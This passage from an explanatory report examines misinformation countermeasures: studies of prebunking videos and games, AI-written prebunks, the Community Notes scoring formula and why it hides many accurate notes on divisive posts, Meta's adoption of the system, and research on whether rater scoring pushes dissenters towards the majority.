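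Both camps have a stake in the answer. Two leading inoculation researchers co-wrote the meta-analysis, and one of them, Sander van der Linden, helped create *Bad News*. The critics are testing their own earlier conclusion. Pfander's *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* outlines another meta-analysis, which would apply the same measures to raw data from many kinds of intervention.

Some of the disagreement is about what people are supposed to tell apart. Roozenbeek and colleagues asked viewers to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, and the manipulative posts weren't always false. In the laboratory, the videos improved recognition of the techniques by between 0.28 and 0.68 standard deviations. The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, some viewers got a single question asking which technique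 a headline used. Across 22,632 answers, viewers did better than people who had not seen a video, but the effect (0.09) narrowly missed the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile effect. If half of viewers would have answered correctly anyway, that is a gain of four or five percentage points. The question tested only whether viewers could name a technique, so the result is little evidence about whether they believe true news.

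A wider study did check how viewers treated neutral posts. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, tested videos from a Google-backed campaign for the 2024 European elections on 19,735 people aged 45 and over. The 50-second videos slightly widened the gap between how manipulative people rated manipulative posts and neutral ones (by 0.08 to 0.12), without making neutral posts seem more manipulative. But viewers also ticked the name of the manipulation technique more often for neutral posts that didn't use it.

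The study's larger figures for "technique discernment", up to 0.38, hide this mistake. They come from subtracting the share of neutral posts that viewers correctly judged neutral from the share of manipulative posts they correctly identified. A viewer who saw scapegoating in every post would score 100 points, while one who judged every post correctly would score 0.

Judging by the spread of scores in the paper, the long scapegoating video led viewers to spot the technique in roughly 14 percentage points more of the posts that used it, but also to wrongly flag roughly 8 points more of the neutral posts. This improves overall accuracy when half the posts are manipulative, as in the experiment. In a feed of 1,000 posts, 50 of them manipulative, the same changes would mean about 7 more correct detections and 76 more false alarms.

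Other interventions against misinformation can also make people more sceptical. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States, ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 on a four-point scale and belief in true ones by 0.13. Fact-checks that named the politician or outlet behind a claim did better, lowering belief in false claims by 0.35 and in true ones by 0.11. All the American effects had disappeared a week later, and none was significant in Hong Kong. These results support a general worry that warnings increase distrust, but they can't settle the argument over inoculation because the study didn't test prebunking games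 or videos.

### Teaching doubt more carefully

Newer experiments test ways to prevent distrust. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation* found that adding practice with feedback to *Bad News* and a similar game made players better at telling real news from misinformation, mainly because they got better at recognising real news.

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a language model to catalogue the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims. They briefed people on these strategies and reminded them that a persuasive style does not make a claim false. In an experiment with 749 Americans, belief in true claims was 5.08 to 5.09 on a seven-point scale with or without a briefing. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with a briefing, which was not a statistically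 significant difference. For claims that people said were unfamiliar, the gap was 0.42 points wider.

The reminder may matter more than the results for people suggest. When the researchers gave the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash the strategies without the reminder, the model's belief in true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its belief in false claims did not fall. A moderation system built on that model would have become harsher and less accurate.

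All these studies prompt people to judge posts. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested whether people spot techniques unprompted as they scroll, and found that inoculation had limited effect. An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found a small gain in discernment (0.20) but no significant effect on people's intention to share misinformation.

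### Prebunks written by AI

Experts need time to write a prebunk for each new rumour, and rumours spread quickly before an election. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the prebunks. They gave the model an article promoting a rumour, a carefully revised prompt and facts from a "Rumor vs. Reality" page run by CISA, the US agency that helps protect election systems. The prebunks covered five rumours, including claims of padded voter rolls and hacked voting machines.

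In August 2024, 4,293 registered voters read either a prebunk of one rumour or an unrelated article about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour from the right-wing site Breitbart. Average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a ten-point scale among voters who hadn't read the prebunk, but barely moved, from 4.85 to 4.78, among those who had. The benefit held for Republicans and Democrats and was smaller but still significant a week later.

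The prebunk also reduced the fall in confidence that votes would be counted accurately nationwide, but that effect was no longer significant after a week. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* (2026), announcing the study's journal publication, nevertheless says the effect on confidence lasted. The researchers refined the prompt by reviewing drafts about one rumour, then used the model's articles about the others unedited. These seemed to work as well, but each rumour had only a fifth of the participants, so the study could have missed modest differences.

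The experiment shows that AI can make people harder to persuade, but it is weaker evidence that AI helps them tell true claims from false ones. Prebunked voters did become more confident in true facts about elections, which is evidence against blanket distrust, but the researchers did not test whether they would also dismiss a true report of an election fault. One of the Breitbart articles claimed that improperly updated software gave Joe Biden thousands of votes in Michigan. In 2020, unofficial results from the state's Antrim County did wrongly credit Biden with thousands of votes, until officials corrected the error. A careful prebunk would confirm the mistake and deny the fraud, so that readers don't learn to dismiss every such report as a rumour.

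AI may also predict rumours and tailor the warnings. Faktograf's *Prebunking at scale* describes a project by European fact-checkers, with money from Google's charitable arm, to build a tool that predicts the topic and language of coming misinformation so they can publish a warning first. The United Nations Development Programme's *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Prebunking?* describes a prototype in development that would predict rumours, profile its young users to adjust the tone of each message, and have them pass the warnings on to older relatives. Tailored messages are harder for outsiders to check because each person may see a different one.

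### When a warning becomes propaganda

A prebunk tries to make people resist a message they have not yet heard. That protects them if the sponsor is right, but the same warning, example and refutation are propaganda if the sponsor is wrong or dishonest. If the water authority pays for the prebunk about poisonous tap water a month before the nurse posts about lead, her neighbours will take her post for the rumour they were warned about.

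A lot depends on who picks the claims. For the European campaign, Google worked with Moonshot, an organisation that counters online harms. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* describes an approach based on academic research, 12 interviews with European experts and lessons from earlier campaigns. Moonshot found that false narratives around elections often target governments and democratic institutions. That may well be accurate, but a campaign that concentrates on such narratives does more to protect governments from false attacks than to protect voters from governments' false claims. Sponsors could reduce the problem by publishing the claims they considered and their reasons for leaving some out.

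People also need to know who is warning them, so they can take the sponsor's interests into account. In the UNDP design, a grandmother would hear the message from her grandson and might never learn that a UN agency's software had shaped it. Disclosure would be even more important if platforms developed inoculations with academics and government agencies, as Linegar and colleagues suggest.

Some claims that officials once rejected have turned out to be true, and a warning against such a claim is hard to take back. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite the "continued influence effect", in which misinformation keeps shaping people's thinking after a correction, as a reason to prebunk. A mistaken prebunk would presumably linger in the same way. Sponsors would have to record each warning, its evidence and the accounts that received it, so that they could send those accounts a correction. The source can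 also disappear, as happened with the CISA page that supplied the facts for Linegar and colleagues' prebunks, which now survives only as an archived copy.

### Does teaching techniques take no side?

Defenders of prebunking say that teaching techniques avoids these problems. PERIL, a research lab that studies extremism, writes in *Prebunking Against Online Hate* (2026) that prebunking "does not tell people what to think". The evidence partly supports this. Roozenbeek and colleagues found that their videos worked about equally well across the political spectrum, and the videos' jokes attacked no party. Viewers who learn to recognise scapegoating can also recognise it when the sponsor does it.

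But a lesson that affects left-wing and right-wing viewers equally may still not treat left-wing and right-wing speakers equally, because the choice of techniques can favour one kind of speaker. Suppose the nurse writes "They are poisoning our children and hiding it", while the water authority states that its supply "meets all applicable standards". Viewers trained to spot emotional language would grow suspicious of the nurse, because she uses fear and blame, but not of the authority, even if she is right and it is wrong.

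Guo and colleagues found appeals to emotion in about 65% of the claims they catalogued, most of which fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. But they did not count how often true news makes the same appeals, so we can't tell from this figure whether emotional appeals are a sign of falsehood. Their reminder that persuasive techniques don't prove a claim false is therefore important.

Recognising some techniques also requires a judgement about the facts. In two trials with more than 6,000 American adults, PERIL's *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online* (2026) used human and AI presenters to teach viewers to recognise four techniques in antisemitic posts. One was "manufactured doubt", which it defined as asking misleading questions to undermine "settled facts". That is a sound lesson about Holocaust denial, because the historical evidence is overwhelming. Applying it to the tap water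 requires somebody to decide whether the water's safety is settled, and that decision determines whether the nurse's questions count as manipulation or a public service.

A fair test would use true and false claims from both sides of a dispute and check which ones the prebunk makes people reject. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* comes close, using true and false statements both for and against climate action. An inoculation that encouraged people to think about accuracy did not make them worse at recognising true statements against climate action, which is reassuring. It made them slightly better (by 0.11) at spotting false statements against climate action, but no better at spotting false ones in favour of it.

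## How does Community Notes decide that people agree?

Classifiers, chatbots and prebunks all depend on somebody deciding what is true or which claims deserve a warning. Community Notes instead uses a formula to choose which notes to display, based on users' ratings. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can work out when the formula counts people "from different points of view" as agreeing.

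### One note, from draft to display

Suppose a contributor, a user enrolled in the programme, sees the nurse's post about lead. She drafts a note: "The water authority's last published test found lead below the legal limit. No independent laboratory has published a test." She adds a link to the results. New contributors can only rate notes, and they earn the right to write them after at least five of their ratings match a note's eventual status. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had released by March 2025, and found that 36% of contributors had earned that right by then.

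Other contributors now rate the draft as helpful (which counts as 1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Every hour, X fits a statistical model to the whole stock of ratings. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model while working at Twitter, when the programme still had that name. For each rater and note, it predicts

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

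The overall mean reflects how readily contributors in general call notes helpful. Leniency measures the same tendency in one person, so approval from someone who likes almost every note counts for little. The two viewpoints are positions on a line with zero in the middle. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive and the model predicts a better rating; if they are on opposite sides, it predicts a worse one. The note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms don't account for, and X bases its decision mainly on that number.

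Since the model has no data on anyone's politics, it fits whichever line best explains the ratings. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* includes an expert's example of how this could go wrong: if contributors in some country rated notes based on which football star a post supported, the line would reflect that divide and miss the political one. In practice, the line mostly reflects politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared it with independent estimates of users' politics in 13 countries, and it followed the main political divide in all of them. In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of those on Democratic members' posts fell on the other.

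### Why one-sided approval doesn't count

The system minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings plus a penalty on each number it fits. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of a helpfulness score but only 0.03 times the square of a viewpoint score. This fivefold difference makes the system favor notes that people with different viewpoints agree are helpful.

Suppose everyone who has rated a note stands at +0.8 on the viewpoint line, and their ratings are 0.4 higher than the mean and their leniency would predict. The model could explain this by giving the note a helpfulness of 0.4, at a penalty of 0.15 × 0.4² = 0.024. It could explain the ratings equally well by giving the note a viewpoint of 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, at a penalty of only 0.0075. The lowest total penalty comes from attributing about 0.3 of the extra approval to shared viewpoint and about 0.1 to helpfulness,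 so the note stays hidden however many like-minded people approve of it.

Now suppose raters at −0.8 approve just as strongly. With a note viewpoint of 0.5, the model would predict that their ratings are 0.4 lower than usual, but they are 0.4 higher. No single note viewpoint can fit both groups, so the model has to attribute the approval to helpfulness.

To appear under the post, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between -0.5 and 0.5. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) lists further conditions, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. Once a note meets them all, X waits another 30 to 60 minutes before showing it to everyone. The note's status can still change until it locks two weeks after the contributor wrote the note. Notes with very low helpfulness scores become Not Helpful, and all other notes stay at Needs More Ratings.

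Wojcik and colleagues deliberately chose the heavy penalty on helpfulness because they cared more about keeping bad notes off posts than about displaying every good one. Bad notes would harm users and Twitter's reputation. In the terms of automated moderation, they set a high threshold to get high precision.

X has since added other scoring models, including one from late 2025 that can display notes with fewer ratings, so these two conditions no longer describe the whole system. In Laprevotte's approximate reconstruction of the core model, only 59.2% of the notes that X displayed met both.

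### Notes that too few people rate

The penalty on helpfulness has a side effect. It acts as if every note began with about nine imaginary ratings that showed no support. Laprevotte puts this as

helpfulness = average support × *k* / (*k* + 8.97),

where *k* is the number of ratings and average support is how far they exceed what the overall mean, leniency and viewpoint predict. A note with average support of 0.6 scores 0.32 after ten ratings and stays hidden. After eighteen equally good ratings it scores 0.40 and appears.

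| Average support | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.40 or less | No number is enough |

Waiting for more ratings makes sense, since otherwise a few friends could put a note on a post within minutes. But the formula also means that a helpful rating can lower a note's score. Say the note about the nurse's post has just reached 0.40 with its eighteenth rating. A nineteenth contributor also rates it helpful, but she is a lenient rater, so her rating exceeds the model's prediction by only 0.3. Total support rises from 10.8 to 11.1, the divisor rises from 26.97 to 27.97, and the score falls to 0.397, back below the threshold.

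Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that met every core condition except the 0.40 threshold. About a third of them had average support above 0.40 and lacked only enough ratings. Many will never get them. Among those at least six months old, 44.3% had received no further ratings that counted after their first day, since contributors mostly rate the notes they happen to see, and posts soon drop out of people's feeds. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) attribute some of the slowness to the way the model, after adjusting for viewpoint, gives all raters equal influence on helpfulness. They propose adding a measure of each rater's quality, so that the system could decide on a note with fewer ratings.

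The shortage affects small languages most. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, counted 1,921 notes in Greek script among 2.33 million. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X displayed 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% overall. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek figure to 11.68%. The formula treats Greek notes much like any others, but there are too few Greek raters to meet its requirements.

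### What displayed notes achieve

Published notes are mostly accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and another in which notes and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed. Vaccine notes have a large body of published evidence to cite, so the 98% figure may not hold for notes about politicians.

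Some of this quality comes from professional fact-checkers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 3.5% of proposed notes cited a fact-checking organisation, but in the United States 21.3% of those notes reached Helpful status, well above the usual rate. The rate was highest, at 26.9%, when right-leaning contributors cited fact-checkers. Raters apparently trust a fact-check more when it is cited by someone from the side that usually distrusts fact-checkers, though these contributors may also have chosen easier cases.

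Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users, showing some a misleading post alone and others the same post with its note. In December 2021, notes chosen by the model made people 41% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the previous rule, an 84% majority of raters. But Twitter used that survey to choose among several models, which tends to overstate the chosen model's effect. In a new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, the effect was 26%, though that survey also included notes that scored too low for display. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

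The surveys included only posts that contributors had marked as potentially misleading, so they can't show whether notes help people tell true posts from false ones, or how a mistaken note affects people's view of a true post. The results also depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether a post was "accurate", rather than whether people agreed with its claim, the notes had no significant effect. Wojcik and colleagues speculate that some people accept that the specific claim is false but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth.

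Notes also slow the spread of posts. In Twitter's own randomised test, people who saw notes on posts were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost them. Laprevotte summarises later studies that found a 45% to 62% fall in reposts.

Most notes arrive late. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that half of the notes that became Helpful in early 2025 did so more than 15 hours after the post went up. Laprevotte gives an average delay of 26 hours across X's history, and cites research in which notes typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If a note halves the sharing that remains, it prevents about a tenth of the total. That would explain why another study he cites found that introducing Community Notes only slightly reduced overall engagement with misinformation.

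### What the requirement for agreement leaves out

X displays about one proposed note in ten. Of the notes that argued a post was misleading, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 11.97% became Helpful, 2.81% became Not Helpful, and the other 85.22% never reached either status. Some of those surely should have stayed hidden. But the Oversight Board cites a study which found that, when someone had proposed an accurate note on a misleading post, the note never appeared on 74% of those posts.

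The share of notes that appear depends heavily on their subject. Raters of all political persuasions dislike fraudsters, and 39% of notes about scams, frauds and impersonation reached Helpful status. Election notes reached it much less often. The table compares them with all notes from the same country, from a month before each vote to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
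|---|---|---|
| United States, presidential, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, general, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, legislative, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, federal, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Posts by politicians and other divisive figures seldom get a displayed note. Among posts with proposed notes, 3% of Elon Musk's and fewer than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign received one that everyone could see. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call this undermoderation and argue that it follows from the design. If one camp finds a correction helpful and the other does not, the model attributes the difference to viewpoint and gives the note a low helpfulness score, even if the note is entirely true.

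These comparisons don't prove that X hid more *accurate* notes about elections than about other subjects. The researchers did not check which hidden notes were right, and contributors write many partisan ones. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71.2% of notes took their author's political side. A system that displayed election notes as often as notes about scams would probably display many bad ones. But the argument about the design holds regardless of how many notes are bad, because the model's only information about the facts comes from the ratings.

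Politics isn't the only thing that divides raters. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note a position on two scales instead of one. Adding the second scale cut the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third hardly helped. Notes about COVID and Ukraine lay furthest from the middle of the second scale, and notes about immigration, the most politically divisive topic, lay close to the middle. The researchers interpret this scale as trust in institutions. To check that it didn't just separate notes by topic, they estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, and found that these positions still helped to predict how people rated notes on both. This shows that there is a second divide, but not conclusively that it is about trust.

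Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X displayed 71.5% of the fifth that divided raters least on the second line and 11.7% of the fifth that divided them most. Adopting the two-line model would not by itself get the most divisive fifth displayed, because their helpfulness scores were low with either model. Some of them may have been worse notes. X would also have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both divides, which would hide more notes, or across either one, which would show more.

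The note about the nurse's post probably won't be shown, even though it is accurate, including its statement that nobody independent has tested the water. Lead in the water isn't obviously a left-wing or right-wing issue. People who trust the water authority will find its test results helpful, and people who suspect a cover-up won't, whichever way they vote.

### Zero out of 24,000

On 2 June 2026 Los Angeles held the first round of its mayoral election. The next night, a lag in the Associated Press's automated feed added new votes for some candidates about a minute before those for Spencer Pratt, the prominent conservative challenger. Somebody took a screenshot during that minute, and posts soon claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes. One post drew 4.6 million views. The complete update gave him 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. PolitiFact rated the claim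 false on 8 June, in McCullough's *No, Spencer Pratt didn't get zero votes* (2026). The Trump administration's federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had also called it false after reviewing the county's records.

DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, searched X's public data and found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes correctly debunked the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results, and eight argued that it was true. None of the 60 became Helpful, although the accurate notes had plenty of ratings. A tool that separates neglected notes from deadlocked ones classified nearly all of the notes about Pratt as deadlocked.

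She concludes that a political camp with a strong motive to believe a falsehood can in effect block its correction. The evidence fits this, but nobody knows why each rater voted as they did, and one notorious failure can't establish how often this happens. Her first count also came only eight days after the vote, when some notes could still have changed status. But in October, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) confirmed that no note on the rumour had ever cleared the process. The rumour was about as easy to check as election rumours get, so notes on harder ones are unlikely to do better where the same camps are involved.

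The threshold blocked both the 51 accurate notes and the eight false ones. An 84% majority rule would not have protected against false notes if most raters had come from the camp that believed the rumour.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes to display more notes without changing how the model estimates raters' viewpoints. His rule compares the ratings behind a note with those behind notes that X has already displayed, instead of using the note's helpfulness score. For each side of the viewpoint line, it calculates the total support, the total opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters far from the middle, which gives eight numbers. A note qualifies if it matches or beats the same five or more displayed notes on all eight, whatever their topics.

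The rule has three safeguards. A note fails if another note that X rated Not Helpful had ratings at least as strong on all eight measures. It needs total support worth roughly eight typical ratings. And it must still qualify with one imaginary rating added that opposes it as strongly as the rule allows. Under this rule, more approval can never count against a note.

Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, using only older notes as precedents. The rule would have displayed 105,019 of them, while X displayed 91,670. He judged quality using ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random, because people who come across a note in their own feed are more likely to have taken sides.

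| Notes displayed by | Number | Random ratings that called them helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Both X and the new rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| The new rule only | 35,945 | 85.8% |

The two systems therefore disagree about notes of roughly equal quality. Where they agreed, the new rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster, and 9.3 hours faster on average because X is very slow on some notes. If X kept its own system and added the notes that only the new rule selects, it would display 39.2% more notes, raising the displayed share from 10.7% to 14.9%. About six in seven notes would still be hidden.

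About a third of the added notes met the rule early but no longer did once all their ratings were in, and random raters found those less helpful (82.6% helpful). If X withdrew them, 22,351 added notes would remain, which random raters found helpful 91.0% of the time, as good as X's own displayed notes. The rule would make it harder for organised accounts to suppress a note but easier for them to promote one. A looser version of X's newest scoring model chose slightly better extra notes than the rule did. A replay can't show how people would have rated the notes if X had displayed them earlier.

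The random ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is true. The rule also wouldn't do much about deadlock, because it still requires support from both sides and limited opposition. It could help a good note that eleven people saw, but probably not the notes about Pratt.

### Meta's version

Meta built its programme on X's open-source algorithm when it dropped its American fact-checkers. Contributors on Facebook, Instagram and Threads must be over 18 and have an account that is at least six months old, with either a verified phone number or two-factor login. Meta admits them gradually and at random from a waiting list. Every note must include a link, comply with Meta's Community Standards and pass the vote.

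Meta has disclosed much less than X about how the vote works. In its request for advice from the Oversight Board, *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta explained that the number of raters needed depends on who they are and how often they usually disagree. It told the Board that a note must pass "a certain threshold" but did not say what the threshold is. Meta plans to publish data comparable to X's, but when the Board issued its opinion in March 2026, Meta had given it only summary figures, in confidence. The Board therefore based most of its analysis on X.

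Meta's public figures are modest. By September 2025, more than 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, and Meta had published 6% of them, or about 900 notes across three of the world's largest platforms, according to Çıtak (2025), in *Meta expands Community Notes with user alerts*. Later, when announcing the programme's expansion to 16 Latin American countries, Meta said the daily volume of notes in the United States was double that of the old fact-checks. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* says this may be true but shows that the notes appear on different posts from those that were fact-checked. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X.

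Meta's notes replace only part of its policy on misinformation. Meta says in *Community Notes PAO*, its reply to the Board, that it still removes falsehoods likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with elections. In the United States, other false claims stay up, with a note if contributors agree on one. The Board thinks delays and the small number of published notes cast serious doubt on whether the programme can deal with harmful misinformation. It advised Meta to keep the programme out of countries in conflict, and out of repressive ones until the company can show it protects contributors' identities. Meta has promised to consider the Board's criteria as it expands, and its *Community Notes* page lists Argentina, Bolivia, Chile and Colombia among the countries where testing is beginning.

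### Silence or censorship?

Community Notes cannot remove posts, so its nearest equivalent to wrongful removal is a wrong or misleading note on an acceptable post. If notes cut reposts by about half, a mistaken one would reduce a post's spread roughly as much as a demotion does. Some people also delete their posts after a note appears. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 33.4% of posts with a Helpful note had disappeared by the time they collected the data, compared with 15.1% of posts whose notes never became Helpful. Perhaps people in the first group were more often wrong and knew it, but someone whose true post received a bad note would face the same pressure to delete it.

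The evidence suggests that such mistakes are much rarer than missing corrections, at least when contributors rate in good faith. Most displayed notes that outsiders have checked were accurate, whereas the study the Board cites found that accurate notes were hidden on three-quarters of the misleading posts for which contributors had written them. This balance is partly X's choice, because a lower threshold or a smaller penalty on helpfulness would display more notes, including more mistaken ones.

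A missing note can mislead readers too. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research on the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some false headlines make false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. A reader who has often seen notes on fake videos and crypto scams may assume that an election rumour without a note has been checked and found true. X could counter this by telling readers when contributors have proposed notes but failed to agree on them.

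A deadlock mostly helps the nurse. If she is right about the lead, the people who distrust the water authority will probably block a note on her post that calls the water safe. If she is wrong, they will probably block an accurate correction too, and her neighbours will have no way to tell the two situations apart.

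## Can a crowd system push out dissenters or be captured?

Community Notes also scores the people who rate notes. A contributor's Rating Impact goes up when one of their ratings matches a note's final status, and down when it doesn't. Newcomers must raise this score to five before they can write notes, under a rule Twitter announced in September 2022. Social Media Today explains that a rating raises the score when the contributor gives it before the note has a status, so contributors have to predict the outcome.

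Contributors lose the right to write notes if at least three of their last five ended up as Not Helpful, and they must earn five more points to regain it. A separate filter discards the ratings of anyone who agrees with final outcomes less than two-thirds of the time.

Suppose a chemist in the nurse's city knows that the water authority tested only its newer pipes. When a note says the water is safe, she rates it not helpful. The note becomes Helpful anyway, and her score falls. If an independent test proves her right a month later, her score won't improve as a result, because the note's status locked after two weeks.

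*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this consensus-based auditing, which means judging contributors by whether they agree with the system's final verdicts. X's formula bases those verdicts on its estimate of agreement among raters who usually disagree. The paper argues that under this rule, people with minority views learn to hide them.

### A drift towards the majority

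The researchers use data from 1 June 2022 to 31 May 2023 and treat 1 October 2022 as the date the rule began to take effect. X doesn't publish contributors' viewpoint scores, so they reconstructed the scores by running X's code on the accumulated ratings week by week. They call the side of the viewpoint scale with more contributors the majority and the other side the minority.

After 1 October, the minority's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained on the minority side also moved closer to the middle, from an average distance of 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after that date, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note's viewpoint matched their own fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

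Contributors also turned away from controversial topics, such as national politics, the war in Ukraine and Covid. These topics' share of posts that attracted a new note fell by 3.4 percentage points. The share of posts whose first note became Helpful rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial topics, but from 6.2% to 19.9% on others. Both rose partly because X relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about the same time. Minority raters cut the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points more than other raters did, without rating less overall.

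The researchers sorted topics crudely, classing arguments over the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial and climate change as uncontroversial. Still, the gap between controversial and uncontroversial notes also widened when they ignored topics and counted a note as controversial if it had an extreme viewpoint score.

### Private belief against the cost of dissent

To explain the drift, Alimohammadi and colleagues model a contributor who wants to rate honestly but also expects to pay for disagreeing with the outcome. The rating that best balances the two is

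rating = *ρ* × private belief + (1 − *ρ*) × expected verdict,

where *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the contributor gives to their own belief. The researchers assume that *ρ* falls as a note becomes more controversial.

Say the chemist thinks the note deserves 0.2 out of 1 and expects the system to settle on 0.9. If *ρ* is 0.8, she reports 0.34, which still leans towards "not helpful". If the subject is heated and *ρ* drops to 0.4, she reports 0.62, which leans towards "helpful".

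When everyone rates honestly, the model's estimate of each note's helpfulness approaches the true value as the number of raters and notes grows. When people shift their ratings away from their real opinions, the researchers prove that at least one note's estimate stays wrong no matter how many people rate it. Mild dissenters also end up with viewpoint scores on the majority's side, so the formula underestimates disagreement. The proofs assume that the notes each person rates are chosen at random, but real contributors choose which notes to rate.

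### Did the rule cause the drift?

The timing is a problem for the researchers' explanation. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes the programme's announcement of 21 December 2022, which says that the September requirement applied to new contributors and that X was now extending it to everyone. Established contributors could therefore write notes whatever their rating score for most of the autumn, yet they are the ones who drifted. The table shows the share of each group on the minority side, using two versions of X's code.

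| | Late 2022 | From January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Established contributors, 2022 code | 31.4% | 24.8% |
| Established contributors, 2025 code | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Newcomers, 2022 code | 50.3% | 49.5% |
| Newcomers, 2025 code | 48.8% | 49.6% |

Alimohammadi and colleagues take the difference between the groups as a sign that people who lived through the change became more strategic. But the newcomers, who had to earn their writing rights from the first day, split almost evenly between the two sides and stayed that way. Perhaps they had adapted before anyone could measure them, or perhaps established contributors expected the extension. The table gives no reason to prefer either explanation to a cause unrelated to the rule.

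There were several such causes. Twitter's September announcement also promised larger intakes of contributors, when Engadget put the total at about 15,000. Notes became visible to all American users on 6 October and to the rest of the world on 10 December. The US midterm elections and Elon Musk's takeover came between those dates. After the takeover, according to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), Musk laid off much of the trust and safety staff.

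Newcomers can't have lowered the minority's share just by joining, since half of them were on the minority side. But they could have moved the line between the two sides. Viewpoint scores are relative, and X's code recalculates them from everyone's ratings, so an established contributor's position can shift even if they rate the same way as before. The model's error in predicting the following week's ratings also rose by 76% after the cutoff. If newcomers and new subjects made the viewpoint scores less reliable, the correlation for the 1,202 established raters would have fallen too.

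In a permutation test, the researchers shuffled ratings at random between "before" and "after" 1,000 times and almost never got a fall in correlation as large as the real one (p = 0.004). In a similar test with 10,000 shuffles, they found that established contributors had moved further towards the majority than newcomers (p < 0.001). These results are unlikely to be due to chance, but the tests can't separate the rule's effect from that of anything else that happened in the same weeks. The researchers also found a sudden drop at 1 October in how sharply raters split into two camps, but this can't isolate the rule's effect either, because notes went nationwide five days later.

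Even if the rule did change behaviour, the correlation may have weakened because contributors stopped favouring notes from their own side, which is what Community Notes is meant to encourage. X said it extended the September rule because the rule had raised the average quality of notes. We can't tell from the ratings whether contributors became fairer or more timid.

The retreat from controversial topics fits the incentive better. Notes about scams become Helpful far more often than notes about elections, so writing about scams is a better way to earn points. That would push contributors away from divisive subjects even if every rating they gave were honest.

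The extension on 21 December would allow a better test. Established contributors just below a score of five lost the right to write notes, unless their own notes had earned them an exemption, while those just above five kept it. If the rule causes conformity, the two groups' ratings should diverge after that date.

### Weighting raters by consistency

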